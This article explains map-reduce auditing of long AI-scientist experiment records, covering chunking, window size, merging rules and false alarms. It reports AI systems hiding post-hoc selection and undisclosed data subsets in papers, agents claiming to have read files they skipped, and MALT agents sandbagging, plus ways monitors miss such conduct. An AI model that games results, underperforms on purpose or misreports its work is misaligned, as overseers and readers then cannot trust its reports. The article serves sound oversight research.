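# Auditing long experiment records in chunks with map-reduce

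## What an experiment record contains and why auditors split it

Map-reduce auditing is a way of checking experiments that an AI system has run with little or no human help. Researchers call such a system an AI scientist. It takes a topic, proposes a hypothesis, writes and runs code to test it, and writes a paper on the outcome. The record of the run consists of the paper and the system's plans, code versions, execution logs and result files. An auditor, usually another language model, checks the record to see whether the paper describes the work accurately. Many records are too long for a model to check reliably in one reading, so the auditing software splits the record into chunks, has a model check each one, and merges the findings. Splitting the record makes some errors harder to find, because an auditor can detect them only by comparing two distant parts.

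### What a run leaves behind

*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail what The AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and its university partners, stores. A run begins with an idea, which consists of a title, the reasoning behind the idea and a proposed experimental plan. In the version that starts without a human-written template, Claude Sonnet 4 then writes a short plan and a Python script for each experiment, and an interpreter runs the script immediately. The script leaves an error message if it fails, or files of metrics and losses if it succeeds. A second script draws plots from those files, and a model that takes images as input criticises the plots. After each experiment, the system adds notes to a journal. Finally, it writes the paper by filling in a blank conference template section by section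 from its notes and plots.

The experiments form a tree. Each node holds the script, the plan behind it, any error trace, the running time, the metrics, another model's critique of the code, the plotting script, the figures' file paths, comments on the figures, and a final label of "buggy" or "non-buggy". Some nodes only repeat a parent experiment with a different random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training), and others only combine the repeats into means and standard deviations. At the end of each stage, a model picks the most promising node and the search drops the rest. Even an honest record therefore holds many runs that never reach the paper, and an auditor must work out which of them would have changed the published numbers.

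Other systems store their work differently. *TraceML* (2026), which compares human and AI work in machine-learning competitions, tracked the coding agent Codex through Git commits, which are saved versions of its working folder. A second system, MLEvolve, wrote a search journal in which every version has one parent. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) audited three kinds of record: 50 separate capsules of notebooks and transcripts from a system called Kosmos, one unstructured folder from a coding agent, and its own system's tree of checkpoints. Someone has to put such files in a single order before software can split them, and that order is partly a choice.

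Length varies just as much. Models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, at very roughly four characters each in English. *IdeaTrail* (2026) collects 1,170 histories of agents working on scientific ideas. Counted in their full stored format, only 17 fit within 64,000 tokens, and the longest is 255,865. A record with many rounds of training can be far longer. *AutoSFT* (2026) breaks down the trace of one agent that spent eleven and a half hours choosing training data for a small language model. The trace contains 877 model calls and 9.86 million bytes, or roughly 2.5 million tokens at the rate above. The agent's reasoning took up 16.3% of it and training output 13.4%. A fifth of the trace was repetition, because the agent re-read its stored history (11.8%) and its software kept replacing old text with summaries to make room (8.3%). An auditor of such a trace therefore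 sees the same fact several times, in versions that may not agree.

### What an auditor looks for

A clean run proves little. A script can finish with exit code 0, the computer's signal for success, while it breaks the experimental plan, and *Beyond Execution* (2026) calls such silent violations "methodological hallucinations". Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, examined two AI scientist systems for four faults in particular:

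- choosing benchmarks (standard test sets) on which a good score comes easily;
- data leakage, where information from the test data finds its way into training;
- misuse of metrics, such as reporting only the flattering one;
- post-hoc selection, where the system tries many variants and reports the one that happened to do best on the test data.

The last of these is nearly invisible in a finished paper, and an auditor who has the logs and code does much better than one who has only the paper.

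Auditors can also divide the work by what they check. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, gives a research auditor three jobs: checking the code that computes a result, checking that the reported result follows from the code, and checking the data that the analysis starts from. Ordinary software can do some of this without a model. In Dong's test of reported results, a program that traced every number to its source flagged all 49 reports that disagreed with their results file or run log. It flagged none of the 25 reports in which the same wrong number appeared in the report, results file and log. The model auditor, whose standard version uses GPT-5.6 Terra, flagged 23 of those 25. Of 140 items with faulty data, a rule-based validator caught 92 and the model caught 65. Together they caught 112, so neither could replace the other. Each item in the test of reported results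 was a single report with its results file and log, which is much easier to take in at once than the record of a whole project.

Keyword search is not enough either. In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) searched the logs of agents on cybersecurity tasks for words that usually mark a refusal, such as "sorry", and missed refusals that were worded differently. They also consider it impractical for people to read every transcript in a large collection. A model therefore has to read most of a record, and two figures describe how well it does: its recall (the share of real errors it finds) and its false-alarm rate (the share of sound records it flags). Both are needed because an auditor that flags everything has perfect recall but is useless.

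### The length a model accepts and the length it checks reliably

A model's context window is the most text it can take in during one call. (A window of the record, by contrast, is one contiguous piece of the record given to a model in a single call.) According to *What is context rot*, a help page from the software vendor Plannotator, context windows grew from 2,048 tokens for GPT-3 in 2020 to over a million for leading models in 2026. A record of 400,000 tokens fits in the context windows of those models, but auditors still need to split it.

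The length that a model checks reliably is shorter. The evidence closest to auditing comes from a 2026 study of monitors, which are models that read the transcripts of coding agents and look for harmful behaviour. In *Classifier Context Rot*, Martin and Roger found that Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 missed harmful actions 2 to 30 times more often after 800,000 tokens of harmless text was added. All three models have successors, so the exact figures may be out of date.

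The drop begins well before such lengths, at least for some models. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compares 26 models on questions about documents and reports a median loss of 10.4 percentage points between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. Older open models such as Llama 3.1 405B lost more than 25 points. Many models also invented more. GLM 4.5 Air answered questions about things not in the documents 3.4% of the time at the shorter length and 12.4% at the longer. In an audit, such inventions would cause false alarms. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that length itself reduces performance, even when the model has retrieved all the relevant information. That result comes from five models and four tasks.

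In *How Agent Skills Fail under Long Contexts* (2026), Codex with GPT-5.4 mini passed a code-audit task in 8 of 10 runs when the surrounding text was about 11,000 characters long, and in 3 of 10 when it was about 299,000. It made no difference whether the extra text was relevant. The model still met over 92% of the requirements in the long runs, but a few omissions were enough to fail a run. With only ten runs at each length, the difference could be chance (p = 0.07), and a second task showed no drop. There is probably no single length at which checking becomes unreliable, so anyone building an auditor has to measure this for their own model and task.

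When the input is long, an agent that opens files for itself may also leave some of them unopened. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models file-review tasks that fitted easily into their context windows. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file untouched, even though a single distinctive line from a file would have counted as touching it. In four out of five of those incomplete reviews, the agent either claimed to have read everything or didn't mention the gap. Coverage rose when the agent had to hand parts of the job to subagents, which are separate model calls with their own context, but full coverage was still far from guaranteed because the agent decided how to divide the reading.

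### The map step and the reduce step

Map-reduce auditing takes that decision away from the model. The name comes from distributed computing, where a "map" function processes each piece of a large data set separately and a "reduce" function combines the outputs. A program cuts the record into windows *c*₁, *c*₂, …, *c*ₙ. In the map step, each window goes to a worker, which is one model call with the audit instructions and that window as its input. The worker writes a short report:

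*r*ᵢ = worker(*c*ᵢ)

A useful report quotes the suspicious lines and gives their place in the record. In the reduce step the manager, one more model call, reads the reports, drops duplicates, weighs the findings against each other and gives a verdict on the whole record:

verdict = manager(*r*₁, *r*₂, …, *r*ₙ)

Every window now goes to a model, and no model has to process a long input. The workers do not depend on each other, so they can all run at once. If there are too many reports for one manager, several managers can each merge a batch, and another can merge their results.

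The formulas also show where information can be lost, since the manager reads only the workers' reports. If 25 workers each write 300 tokens on a record of 400,000 tokens, the manager reads 7,500 tokens, under 2% of the record's length. When a worker leaves out a detail that seemed harmless, the manager never sees it, even if it matters later. Designers have tried to limit this loss by overlapping neighbouring windows, passing notes from worker to worker, keeping a shared ledger of facts, and sending the auditor back to the raw record. Whether plain splitting helps depends on how much the shorter readings improve the audit and how many errors straddle a cut.

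A worker's instructions also have to state that it has only a fragment. Dong's study of scientific code illustrates this, although the texts there were single steps of coding problems, not windows of a record. When the instructions opened with the whole research problem, the auditor flagged 68.7% of the correct programs at least once in eight readings, sometimes because one step did not solve the entire problem. When Dong rewrote the task around the single step and left the programs unchanged, false alarms fell to 36.0%, but recall also fell, from 87.7% to 72.8%.

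### An invented record with four errors

In this invented example, an AI scientist has trained and tested a classifier, producing a record of 400,000 tokens. The auditing software splits the record into 25 non-overlapping windows of 16,000 tokens each. The paper is in window 25. The record contains four errors, and for each one the table gives the distance in tokens between the facts that together reveal it.

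| Error | What went wrong | Where it stands | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A script reports training accuracy as test accuracy | Window 9 | Within one window |
| B | A data file fails to load, and the code that follows silently uses a 500-example subset | Last lines of window 12, first lines of window 13 | A few lines |
| C | The test-file list shares 40 of its 2,000 entries with the training list | Test list in window 2, training list in window 21 | 288,000 to 320,000 tokens |
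| D | There are 24 unnumbered runs, at most two per window, but the paper gives only the mean of three runs, with a statement that there were no others | Runs in windows 5 to 22, paper in window 25 | Up to 336,000 tokens |

The map step handles errors like A well because one worker has all the evidence. B, C and D are cross-window errors, meaning that detecting each one requires combining facts from two or more windows.

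In error B, the facts are almost adjacent, but the cut falls between them. The worker on window 12 sees a failed load at the very end, which is common in logs and usually leads to another attempt. The worker on window 13 sees a script with 500 examples, which could be a deliberate choice. Luo and colleagues found very similar real cases. Agent Laboratory, one of the two systems they studied, evaluated its method on part of the supplied benchmark in one run and on data it had made itself in another, and neither run's paper disclosed this.

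In Error C, each list is fine on its own, but the two share 40 names. A few lines of code would find the overlap if somebody knew both lists existed and thought to compare them. Error C is also the least typical of the four errors. Luo and colleagues found no test-data leakage in either of their systems, and had to plant some by hand to test their detector.

Error D is post-hoc selection, for which their evidence is stronger. They gave The AI Scientist v2 five candidate studies and swapped the test scores so that the candidate with the worst training and validation results had the best test result. The system then chose that candidate in 49% of trials, compared with none before the swap. In the invented record, no window holds more than two runs and the paper discloses three, so no worker sees anything that contradicts the paper. The runs aren't numbered, so a manager counting them from the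 workers' reports can't easily tell whether two mentions refer to different runs or the same one.

Queen and colleagues found a real omission where the evidence was scattered in the same way. They altered claims in a coding agent's final report and asked auditors running on GPT-5.6 Sol to find the changes. One change removed a warning that the agent had used the same validation data to choose its model and to evaluate it. The evidence was still in the agent's folder, spread over separate experiments, but all three auditors who checked that claim missed the change.

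## Where to cut the record

In the invented record, moving the cut at token 192,000 a few hundred tokens in either direction would have given one worker both facts behind error B. It would not have helped with errors C and D, whose facts are much too far apart. Any way of cutting the record keeps some facts together and separates others.

| Where the cuts fall | What stays together | What comes apart |
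|---|---|---|
| After a set number of tokens | Whatever happens to stand close by | Anything that straddles the count, even a single function |
| After a set number of messages | The text of each message | A command and its output |
| At the edges of functions or files | A piece of code from first line to last | A function and the functions it calls; code and its log |
| At the edges of training runs | The plan, script, log and metrics of one run | Runs that need comparing; the runs and the paper |
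| By topic, after rearranging the record | All text on one matter, such as every list of data files | The order of events; facts filed under different topics |

### Counting tokens or messages

Cutting by token count works on any text and gives every worker the same load. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses equal lengths because cuts that follow the content would change window length and cut position together, making it impossible to tell which one affected the score. An auditor has no such reason to ignore the content. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a typical failure, in which a 100-line window ends just after a function's signature (the line with its name and inputs) and the body falls in the next window.

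Messages are a more natural unit in an agent's log, but their length can range from a one-line command to thousands of lines of training output. Code has a milder version of this problem. *cAST* (2025) points out that two passages with the same number of lines can contain very different amounts of code.

In *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) study 1,140 failed agent runs on tasks such as software repair and travel planning, and try to find the step where each run first went wrong. Their program cuts each record into windows, starting a new one when the next step would take the current one past 32,000 characters (roughly 8,000 tokens) or 80 steps. It leaves a single overlong step whole. Once a window holds 10,000 characters, the program may also cut early at a natural break, such as after a step that finishes a task or before a checking agent's verdict flips between pass and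 fail. They don't know whether these breaks help, because every variant of the method they compared used the same windows.

In 28.4% of the runs, more than 100 steps follow the decisive error, so no 80-step window could hold both the error and the end of the run, wherever the record is cut.

### Cutting along functions and runs

Software can find the edges of a function by parsing the code into a syntax tree, which shows how statements nest inside functions and functions inside classes. *cAST* splits any part of the tree that exceeds the size limit into its components, then merges small neighbours to fill the windows. *How Does Chunking Affect Retrieval-Augmented Code Completion?* (2026) describes a simpler method, which keeps each function whole unless it is too long, then splits it between statements. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, replacing fixed line windows with syntax-aware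 ones made a code search find 4.3 percentage points more of the relevant passages in its top five results. This result covers only search, and a worker given the right function can still misjudge it.

Research on security flaws shows that even a whole function is often too little code to judge on its own. *Graph Is the Verifier* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 138 vulnerable functions, each with a summary of its known flaw, and asked whether the function's own code was enough to confirm the flaw. It was not enough for 99 of them. In 60% of those cases the missing evidence was in a function that the examined one called, and in 19% it was in a check on the caller's side. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024) found that none of the 151 vulnerable functions in its sample could be judged alone. For 82 of 90 functions labelled secure, the researchers could also construct a context that made them vulnerable.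 Giving the worker more of the surrounding code is not an easy fix, since *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026) reports that adding context naively does little to solve the problem.

Experiment code has the same weakness. If one function loads the training data and another prints "test accuracy", a cut between them would turn error A, which one worker can catch in the invented record, into a cross-window error. The record also holds many versions of each script, and line numbers shift whenever the agent inserts a line, so a worker's "line 40" could refer to several different lines. Each window therefore needs a label with the code version, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends.

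A training run is usually a better unit for an audit, because the script, its settings and its results are easier to understand together. Some AI scientists already store their work this way. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* describes the tree of nodes that The AI Scientist uses, and *EvoScientist* (2026) pairs every code version with a record of whether it ran, its logs and its scores. Cutting by run also separates work that happened at the same time. *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) describes a system that executes several new experiments in parallel, and a chronological log could mix their output.

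Deciding where a run ends is difficult. In that system, an error closes the current node of the search tree, and any later attempt gets its own node. If error B had happened there and the failed load had stopped the script, cutting at every node would again separate the failure from the workaround. Software that cuts by run should keep a failed attempt with the attempt that follows from it, at least when both fit in one window.

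### Cutting by topic

One form of topic cut only splits the record where the subject changes. *HISR* (2026) has a model divide an agent's household tasks into stages, with a new stage when, for instance, the agent stops searching for an object and starts handling it. It uses the stages to reward the agent during training and keeps them in their original order, so this method would not bring the two file lists of error C any closer together.

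To bring distant text together, the software has to rearrange the record before cutting it. A tool in *Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery* (2026) does something similar when it returns the code, training curves and program output of any earlier run together on request. An auditor's software could similarly place each run's code beside its log, even if the system had stored them in separate folders. It could also gather every list of data files into one window, so that one worker would see both lists in error C.

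Rearranging the record by topic loses the order of events, which some errors depend on. An auditor who suspects post-hoc selection needs to know whether the agent chose a method before or after it had the test scores, so each passage should keep its original position and time. Someone must also pick the topics in advance, and the audit will miss contradictions between topics that nobody thought to group together. Neither *HISR* nor the ARTS paper is about finding errors in research records, so the case for cutting by topic in an audit rests on reasoning for now.

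### The safe-split rule of STITCH

*Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026), from Huawei's CodeArts Model Team, gives the most exact published rule for cutting agent logs. The team's system, STITCH, uses map-reduce to judge step-by-step logs of coding agents, called trajectories. It scores stretches of each log from 1 to 10 and keeps the good ones as training data for other models. It doesn't audit research, and competent coding can be part of a misleading experiment.

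The rule treats a log as a sequence of steps *s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₙ and gives each step a safety value σ, which is 1 if a cut may follow the step and 0 if not. A step is safe once a tool has returned its result, for example, and unsafe while a tool call is still waiting. Two limits, *L*ₘᵢₙ and *L*ₘₐₓ, set the smallest and largest window, counted in steps. If the previous cut came after step *t*ₖ₋₁, the program finds the next one as follows:

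1. It moves forward *L*ₘᵢₙ steps without cutting.
2. From there on, it collects the safe steps into a set *S*ₖ.
3. It cuts after the first safe step in the set, or after *L*ₘₐₓ steps if that comes sooner.

In one formula:

*t*ₖ = min(*S*ₖ ∪ {*t*ₖ₋₁ + *L*ₘₐₓ})

If the minimum window is 20 steps, the maximum is 30, and the previous cut came after step 100, the program can cut after step 120 at the earliest. These limits are invented because the paper gives no values. If the agent starts a training script at step 120 and the output arrives at step 122, the program cuts after step 122 to keep the command with its result. If it finds no safe step by step 130, it cuts there anyway, even if that separates a call from its result. Most agents alternate between calls and results, so a safe step is rarely far off and most windows will be close to the minimum length. The limits count steps, not tokens,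 so a single huge training log could still overload a worker.

The rule would not have helped with error B. The failed load is a tool result, so the invented software's cut after it is safe by STITCH's definition. STITCH also gives each worker a short memory of earlier windows, which might have included the failure. An audit needs a stricter definition, under which cutting after a step that reports an error is unsafe until the agent's next attempt has produced a result.

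The CodeArts team compared STITCH with rejection sampling, a simpler way of filtering training data. After training on data selected by STITCH, Qwen3-Coder-30B, a small open model, solved 43.4% of the real software issues in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 34.4% after training on data from rejection sampling. The gap was smaller for larger models. This comparison covers the whole system, including a statistical filter that discards weak logs before any cutting. The paper doesn't test the system with only the safe-split rule removed, so the rule's own contribution is unknown.

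### How large the windows should be

A small window gives the worker less to read, but it separates more facts. If the windows have equal length *w* and the first cut falls at random, two facts at distance *d* end up in different windows with probability *d*/*w*, or always if *d* is at least *w*. For facts 2,000 tokens apart, the probability is 50% with 4,000-token windows, 12.5% with 16,000 and about 3% with 64,000. Small windows also give the manager more to read. At 300 tokens per report, the invented record would produce 30,000 tokens of reports with 4,000-token windows and 2,100 with 64,000-token windows.

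*ChunkRank* (2026) shows that small windows can lower scores on questions that require combining facts from different parts of a text. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 55.1 on such questions when it read the text in one call, but 34.6 when it read the text in pieces. On two sets of simpler questions, splitting made almost no difference. The test was deliberately severe, with texts of about 1,300 tokens split into pieces of at most 256. The software also took the first answer from any piece instead of merging findings, so a good manager might have recovered some of the loss.

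Xu and colleagues offer a way to choose the chunk size with little compute. For each candidate size, the auditor draws a few documents at random, runs the complete map-reduce process on them and averages the scores. The auditor then uses the size with the highest average for the whole collection. Testing seven candidate sizes on five documents each takes 35 trial runs, however large the collection is.

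They tested the procedure on documents of 128,000 tokens, with windows from 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. The table shows the window size chosen using each sample, with its score in brackets. The last column gives the best result from trying every size on every document. Scores run from 0 to 1 and measure how closely an answer or summary matches a reference.

| Task and model | 3 documents | 5 documents | 10 documents | Full search |
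|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, GPT-4o mini | 64K (0.38) | 32K (0.42) | 32K (0.42) | 32K (0.42) |
| Questions, Llama-70B | 2K (0.55) | 16K (0.63) | 16K (0.63) | 16K (0.63) |
| Questions, Qwen-72B | 2K (0.40) | 16K (0.48) | 8K (0.48) | 8K or 16K (0.48) |
| Summaries, GPT-4o mini | 16K (0.15) | 8K (0.14) | 8K (0.14) | 4K or 16K (0.15) |
| Summaries, Llama-70B | 32K (0.23) | 16K (0.24) | 8K (0.28) | 8K (0.28) |
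| Summaries, Qwen-72B | 8K (0.23) | 4K (0.29) | 4K (0.29) | 4K (0.29) |

A sample of five documents was enough to identify the best chunk size for four of the six combinations, including Llama-70B on question answering. Ten documents were enough for five combinations, and three documents were enough for only one. Most of the other choices made with three documents lowered the score by 0.04 to 0.08 points. Xu and colleagues report one outcome per sample size, so their results don't show how often a different five documents would have led to the same choice.

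Splitting a document into chunks of the wrong size can give worse results than reading it whole. On the same questions, Llama-70B scored 0.56 when it read each document in a single call. It scored 0.63 with chunks of 16,000 tokens, but 0.44 with chunks of 1,000 and 0.41 with chunks of 64,000.

The models date from 2024, and current ones probably cope with longer windows, so the sizes in the table are poor guides today. The procedure may stay useful for longer, but Xu and colleagues expect it to work only where confusion from long inputs outweighs the other two kinds of loss in their framework. They tested it on two such tasks. But larger windows helped when Llama-70B had to name a masked speaker in a long dialogue, which depends on clues from all over the text. Its score rose from 0.04 with the smallest windows to 0.17 with the largest, and a single call did slightly better.

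### Choosing the size for an audit

An auditor cares about missed errors, so window sizes should be compared by their recall on planted errors. To measure this, someone alters sound records in known ways and counts how many of the alterations the audit finds at each window size. *Large Language Models for In-File Vulnerability Localization* (Sovrano, Bauer and Bacchelli, 2025) reports a similar test on 794 files of real code that contained known security flaws. The test used windows of 500 to 6,500 characters on six models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3. At the best window size for each model and type of flaw, recall was on average more than 37% higher, in relative terms, than when the model read whole files.

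The best chunk size depended on the type of flaw. For cross-site scripting, where a web page runs code that an attacker has slipped in, five of the six models did best with 500 characters, which is shorter than an average function. For path traversal, where an attacker reaches files outside the permitted folder, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o did best with 6,500 characters, the largest size tested. An audit that looks for both copied test labels and selective reporting may also need two passes with different chunk sizes. The planted errors should cover a range of types and distances, and the audit should report recall separately for each, because a set of purely local errors would favour small chunks.

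Judging window sizes by recall alone would also be misleading. More windows mean more chances to raise an alarm, and precision (the share of alarms that are correct) fell when Sovrano and colleagues split the files. Most of the false alarms arose because the cut had removed context. For example, all the models flagged a database query as unsafe when the code that cleaned the user's input lay outside the window. With 500-character windows, Mixtral 8x22B reached its highest recall for this kind of flaw, 65.7%, but its accuracy was only 12.2%. An auditor should therefore also test each size on unaltered records, set a limit on the false-alarm rate, and choose the size with the best recall among those within the limit.

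Five records are probably too few to pick the best of seven sizes. An audit either finds a planted error or misses it, whereas a question-answering score can take many values. With one error in each of five records, recall can only move in steps of 20 percentage points. If the true recall is 60%, the standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) is about 22 points with five independent errors and 3.5 points with 200. Zhang and colleagues settled on 200 by experiment when they wanted a smaller set of agent runs that would reproduce their full benchmark's scores. With 75 runs, some scores could still be off by more than 10 points. Picking the best size takes less precision than reproducing scores if the sizes differ clearly, and planting several errors in each record reduces the number of records needed.

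The position of the cuts needs testing as well as the window size. Candidate sizes usually double from one to the next, so every cut for a larger size is also a cut for the smaller ones. In the invented record, windows of 16,000, 32,000 and 64,000 tokens all have a cut at token 192,000, which would split error B between two windows at every size. Shifting the first cut by a random amount in each trial keeps one unlucky position from deciding the result.

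## Checking each window alone and merging the verdicts

In the simplest map-reduce audit, every worker gets the same instructions and no information about what the others have read. Some organisations already check agent transcripts this way with Inspect Scout, an open-source program that runs a model over the logs of finished tests. *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, presents it as a tool of the institute. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, uses it to look for cheating, deliberate underperformance and broken test environments, according to its *Running Scout Scans*. The program has split long transcripts automatically since version 0.4.20, which Meridian Labs (2026) dates to March.

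### What a worker receives and returns

Scout's default prompt, described in Meridian Labs' *LLM Scanner*, first tells the model that it is an expert in transcript analysis, then gives the text of the window with every message numbered. Next come the question and the type of answer required, such as yes or no, a number, or a label from a list. The prompt then instructs the model to explain its answer, citing messages by number, and to give the answer on the last line in a fixed format that software can read. The worker's report therefore consists of an answer, an explanation and links to the cited messages. An auditor who wants more can define a form with named fields, such as the number of tool errors and their most common causes.

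Message numbering continues across windows, so "message 412" refers to the same place for every worker and for the manager. Meridian Labs' *Scanner Tools* also describes some defaults that an auditor of experiments would have to change. The program fills each window to 80% of the model's context window. If the model accepts a million tokens, the invented record of 400,000 tokens would all go to a single worker, even if the model checks text of that length poorly. The default prompt introduces each window as a transcript without mentioning that it may be a fragment, and Dong's results suggest that such wording affects false alarms. The program also leaves out system messages, which hold the agent's standing instructions and, in an experiment record, may include the rules that the agent was supposed to follow.

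Splitting adds little to the cost. Xu and colleagues estimate the price of a map-reduce run on a text of *T* tokens, when one model does all the work, roughly as

cost ≈ *p*ᵢₙ(*T* + *L*) + *p*ₒᵤₜ(Σ|*r*ᵢ| + |*y*|)

where *p*ᵢₙ and *p*ₒᵤₜ are the prices per token read and written, |*r*ᵢ| is the length of worker *i*'s report, *L* is the length of the manager's input, and |*y*| is the length of the verdict. A single reading costs *p*ᵢₙ*T* + *p*ₒᵤₜ|*y*|. In the invented record, the difference is 7,500 tokens of reports, which the workers write and the manager reads, against 400,000 tokens of record that someone has to read under either design. The formula ignores the audit instructions, which the software sends once per window. Instructions of 1,000 tokens would add another 24,000. If all the workers run at once, the audit takes only as long as the slowest worker plus the manager.

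### Merging by a fixed rule

The reduce step doesn't need a model if the workers return yes-or-no answers or scores. Scout offers several fixed rules for merging them, and these rules differ greatly in how they treat an error that shows in only one of 25 windows.

| Rule | Verdict on the record | An error that shows in one window |
|---|---|---|
| Any flag | Faulty if at least one worker flags its window | Survives |
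| Highest score | The largest of the 25 scores | Survives |
| Average | The mean of the 25 scores | Fades among 24 clean windows |
| Median or majority vote | The middle score or the most common answer | Disappears |
| Last window | The answer for the final window | Disappears, unless it is in that window |
| Union | One list of all findings, without duplicates | Survives, along with every false alarm |

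Averaging the workers' scores can hide an error that shows up in only one window. Suppose workers score suspicion from 0 to 100. The worker on window 9 gives error A a 90, and the other 24 workers give 5, for an average of 8.4. In a second record, which is sound, two workers give 50 to something slightly odd and the other 23 give 5, for an average of 8.6. The sound record looks worse by average, but comparing the highest scores, 90 and 50, puts the two records in the right order. An average makes more sense for qualities that run through a whole record, such as how well the agent documented its code.

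The merging rule also has to fit the question. If an auditor asks whether the agent failed to disclose its random seed, almost every worker could truthfully answer yes, because almost every window lacks the seed. The any-flag rule would then flag nearly every record. It is better to ask whether the window discloses the seed and to flag the record only if every worker says no. Questions about omissions nearly always need to be reversed this way, because a worker that sees only one window can establish that something is present in the record but not that it is absent.

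### Twenty messages at a time on the MALT transcripts

A small experiment in 2026 compared the highest-score rule with a single reading. Its transcripts came from MALT, a collection that METR (2025) built to measure how well monitors detect behaviour that spoils a test. MALT holds 10,919 transcripts of 21 models working on software and research problems. Some show reward hacking, where an agent gets around the rules of its task, and others show sandbagging, where it deliberately performs below its ability. METR's best monitors caught 80 to 90% of the bad runs at a 5% false-alarm rate when they read whole transcripts, including the agent's reasoning where available.

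The 2026 experiment used 553 transcripts of at most 150,000 tokens, of which 293 were harmless and 260 came from MALT's sandbagging categories. The experimenters first removed the message that had told an agent to misbehave. GPT-4.1 mini then scored each whole transcript from 0 to 100, using METR's instructions for spotting sandbagging. It also scored each window of 20 consecutive messages separately, and the highest window score became the transcript's second score. The alarm threshold was 50.

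| What the agent did | Transcripts | Effect of splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Solved only part of the task, supposedly to help the user learn | About 50 | Caught about 93% of what the whole reading missed |
| Pretended to be a weaker model | About 50 | Caught about 86% of what the whole reading missed |
| Refused the task | About 50 | Caught about 45% of what the whole reading missed |
| Sabotaged the task | About 50 | Slight gain |
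| Reasoned about the task in ways that the work did not require | 53 | Neither method caught any |
| Gave up with resources left | 17 | Neither method caught any |

The percentages are shares of the misses, so they don't give the recall of either method. A recovery of 93% could mean 13 transcripts out of 14 or 37 out of 40. But the comparison strongly favored the split reading, which was wrong on only one transcript in the whole experiment that the single reading got right.

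The experimenters were surprised that GPT-4.1 mini had trouble with transcripts of 150,000 tokens or less, because it accepts a million tokens and had found every planted sentence in OpenAI's retrieval tests. They suspect that the telltale passages sit close together and are harder to notice in a whole transcript, but they didn't measure this. Finding one planted sentence is also easier than judging conduct. Length alone doesn't explain the results, because both methods caught more of the refusals in longer transcripts than in shorter ones.

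Splitting also gives the monitor more attempts. If its scores vary by chance, the highest of ten scores will exceed 50 more often than a single score, even if short windows are no easier to judge. A fair test of window length would have the monitor read the whole transcript ten times and take the highest score. The experiment didn't include this comparison, so part of the gain could have come from repetition.

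The 70 transcripts that both methods missed all scored near 0. MALT's documentation suggests why the transcripts of giving up scored so low. In its example, an agent stopped after using 50.2% of its tokens on a task that people and other models had completed. A 20-message window might show the agent stopping, but it would rarely show that the task was feasible. In the other category, the monitor may not have classified the reasoning as sandbagging. METR warns that agents can do such things for innocent reasons.

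The project took 30 hours and tested one small model, one window size, one threshold and one merging rule. It caught only behaviours that researchers had told an agent to perform, and all of those transcripts came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The only unprompted misbehaviour was the 17 cases of giving up. METR cautions that its prompted examples are often obvious. In one of them, the agent writes in its reasoning that it wants to be a weaker model and should make some errors. An AI scientist that reports the best of 24 runs is unlikely to state its intent so openly.

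### How false alarms add up

Under the any-flag rule, if each of *n* sound windows has the same probability *p* of a false flag, and the flags are independent, the false-alarm rate for the record is

*F* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With 25 windows and a 2% false-flag rate per window, *F* = 1 − 0.98²⁵, or about 40%. Keeping the rate for the whole record at 2% requires a rate per window of about 0.08%, or one false flag in roughly 1,240 windows. The next table shows *F* for the invented record at three window sizes, assuming *p* does not change with window size.

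| False flags per window | 7 windows (64,000 tokens) | 25 windows (16,000 tokens) | 100 windows (4,000 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 72% | 99% |
| 2% | 13% | 40% | 87% |
| 0.5% | 3.4% | 12% | 39% |
| 0.08% | 0.6% | 2.0% | 7.7% |

In practice, false flags are probably not independent. The workers are copies of one model with the same instructions, and a harmless script that looks odd may appear in ten windows. False flags would then cluster in a few records, which lowers *F*. With 25 windows and a 2% false-flag rate per window, *F* can range from 2%, if all the windows of a record are falsely flagged together, to 50%, if no record has more than one false flag.

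False alarms also make recall look better than it is. Suppose the worker on window 9 catches errors like A 70% of the time. The auditor will flag 82% of records that contain such an error, because when the worker misses it, a false flag on another window often gets the record flagged anyway. A test with planted errors should therefore count an error as found only if the report points to it. In a batch of 1,000 records where 100 contain an error like A, the auditor will flag about 82 of those and about 357 of the 900 sound ones, so fewer than one in five alarms will be correct.

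Requiring two flagged windows would cut the false-alarm rate from 40% to about 9%. The auditor would also flag fewer of the records with error A, about 29%, and each of those verdicts would depend on a false flag. Counting flags works only for errors that leave traces in several windows.

The MALT experiment doesn't show this build-up. All the mistakes were misses, and none of the 293 harmless transcripts triggered a false alarm. As a rule of thumb, zero events in *N* trials are compatible with a true rate of up to 3/*N*, so the false-alarm rate for a whole transcript was probably below about 1%. GPT-4.1 mini's false-alarm rate per window must have been lower still.

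We shouldn't expect the same result from an audit of experiments. The monitor had one fairly narrow question to answer, and the evidence was often blatant. A worker on an experiment record looks for several kinds of fault in text full of failed loads, small trial subsets and abandoned runs, most of them innocent. Even with the better instructions, Dong's auditor flagged 36.0% of correct programs at least once in eight readings. If the readings of each program were independent, that implies an average flag rate of at least 5% per reading.

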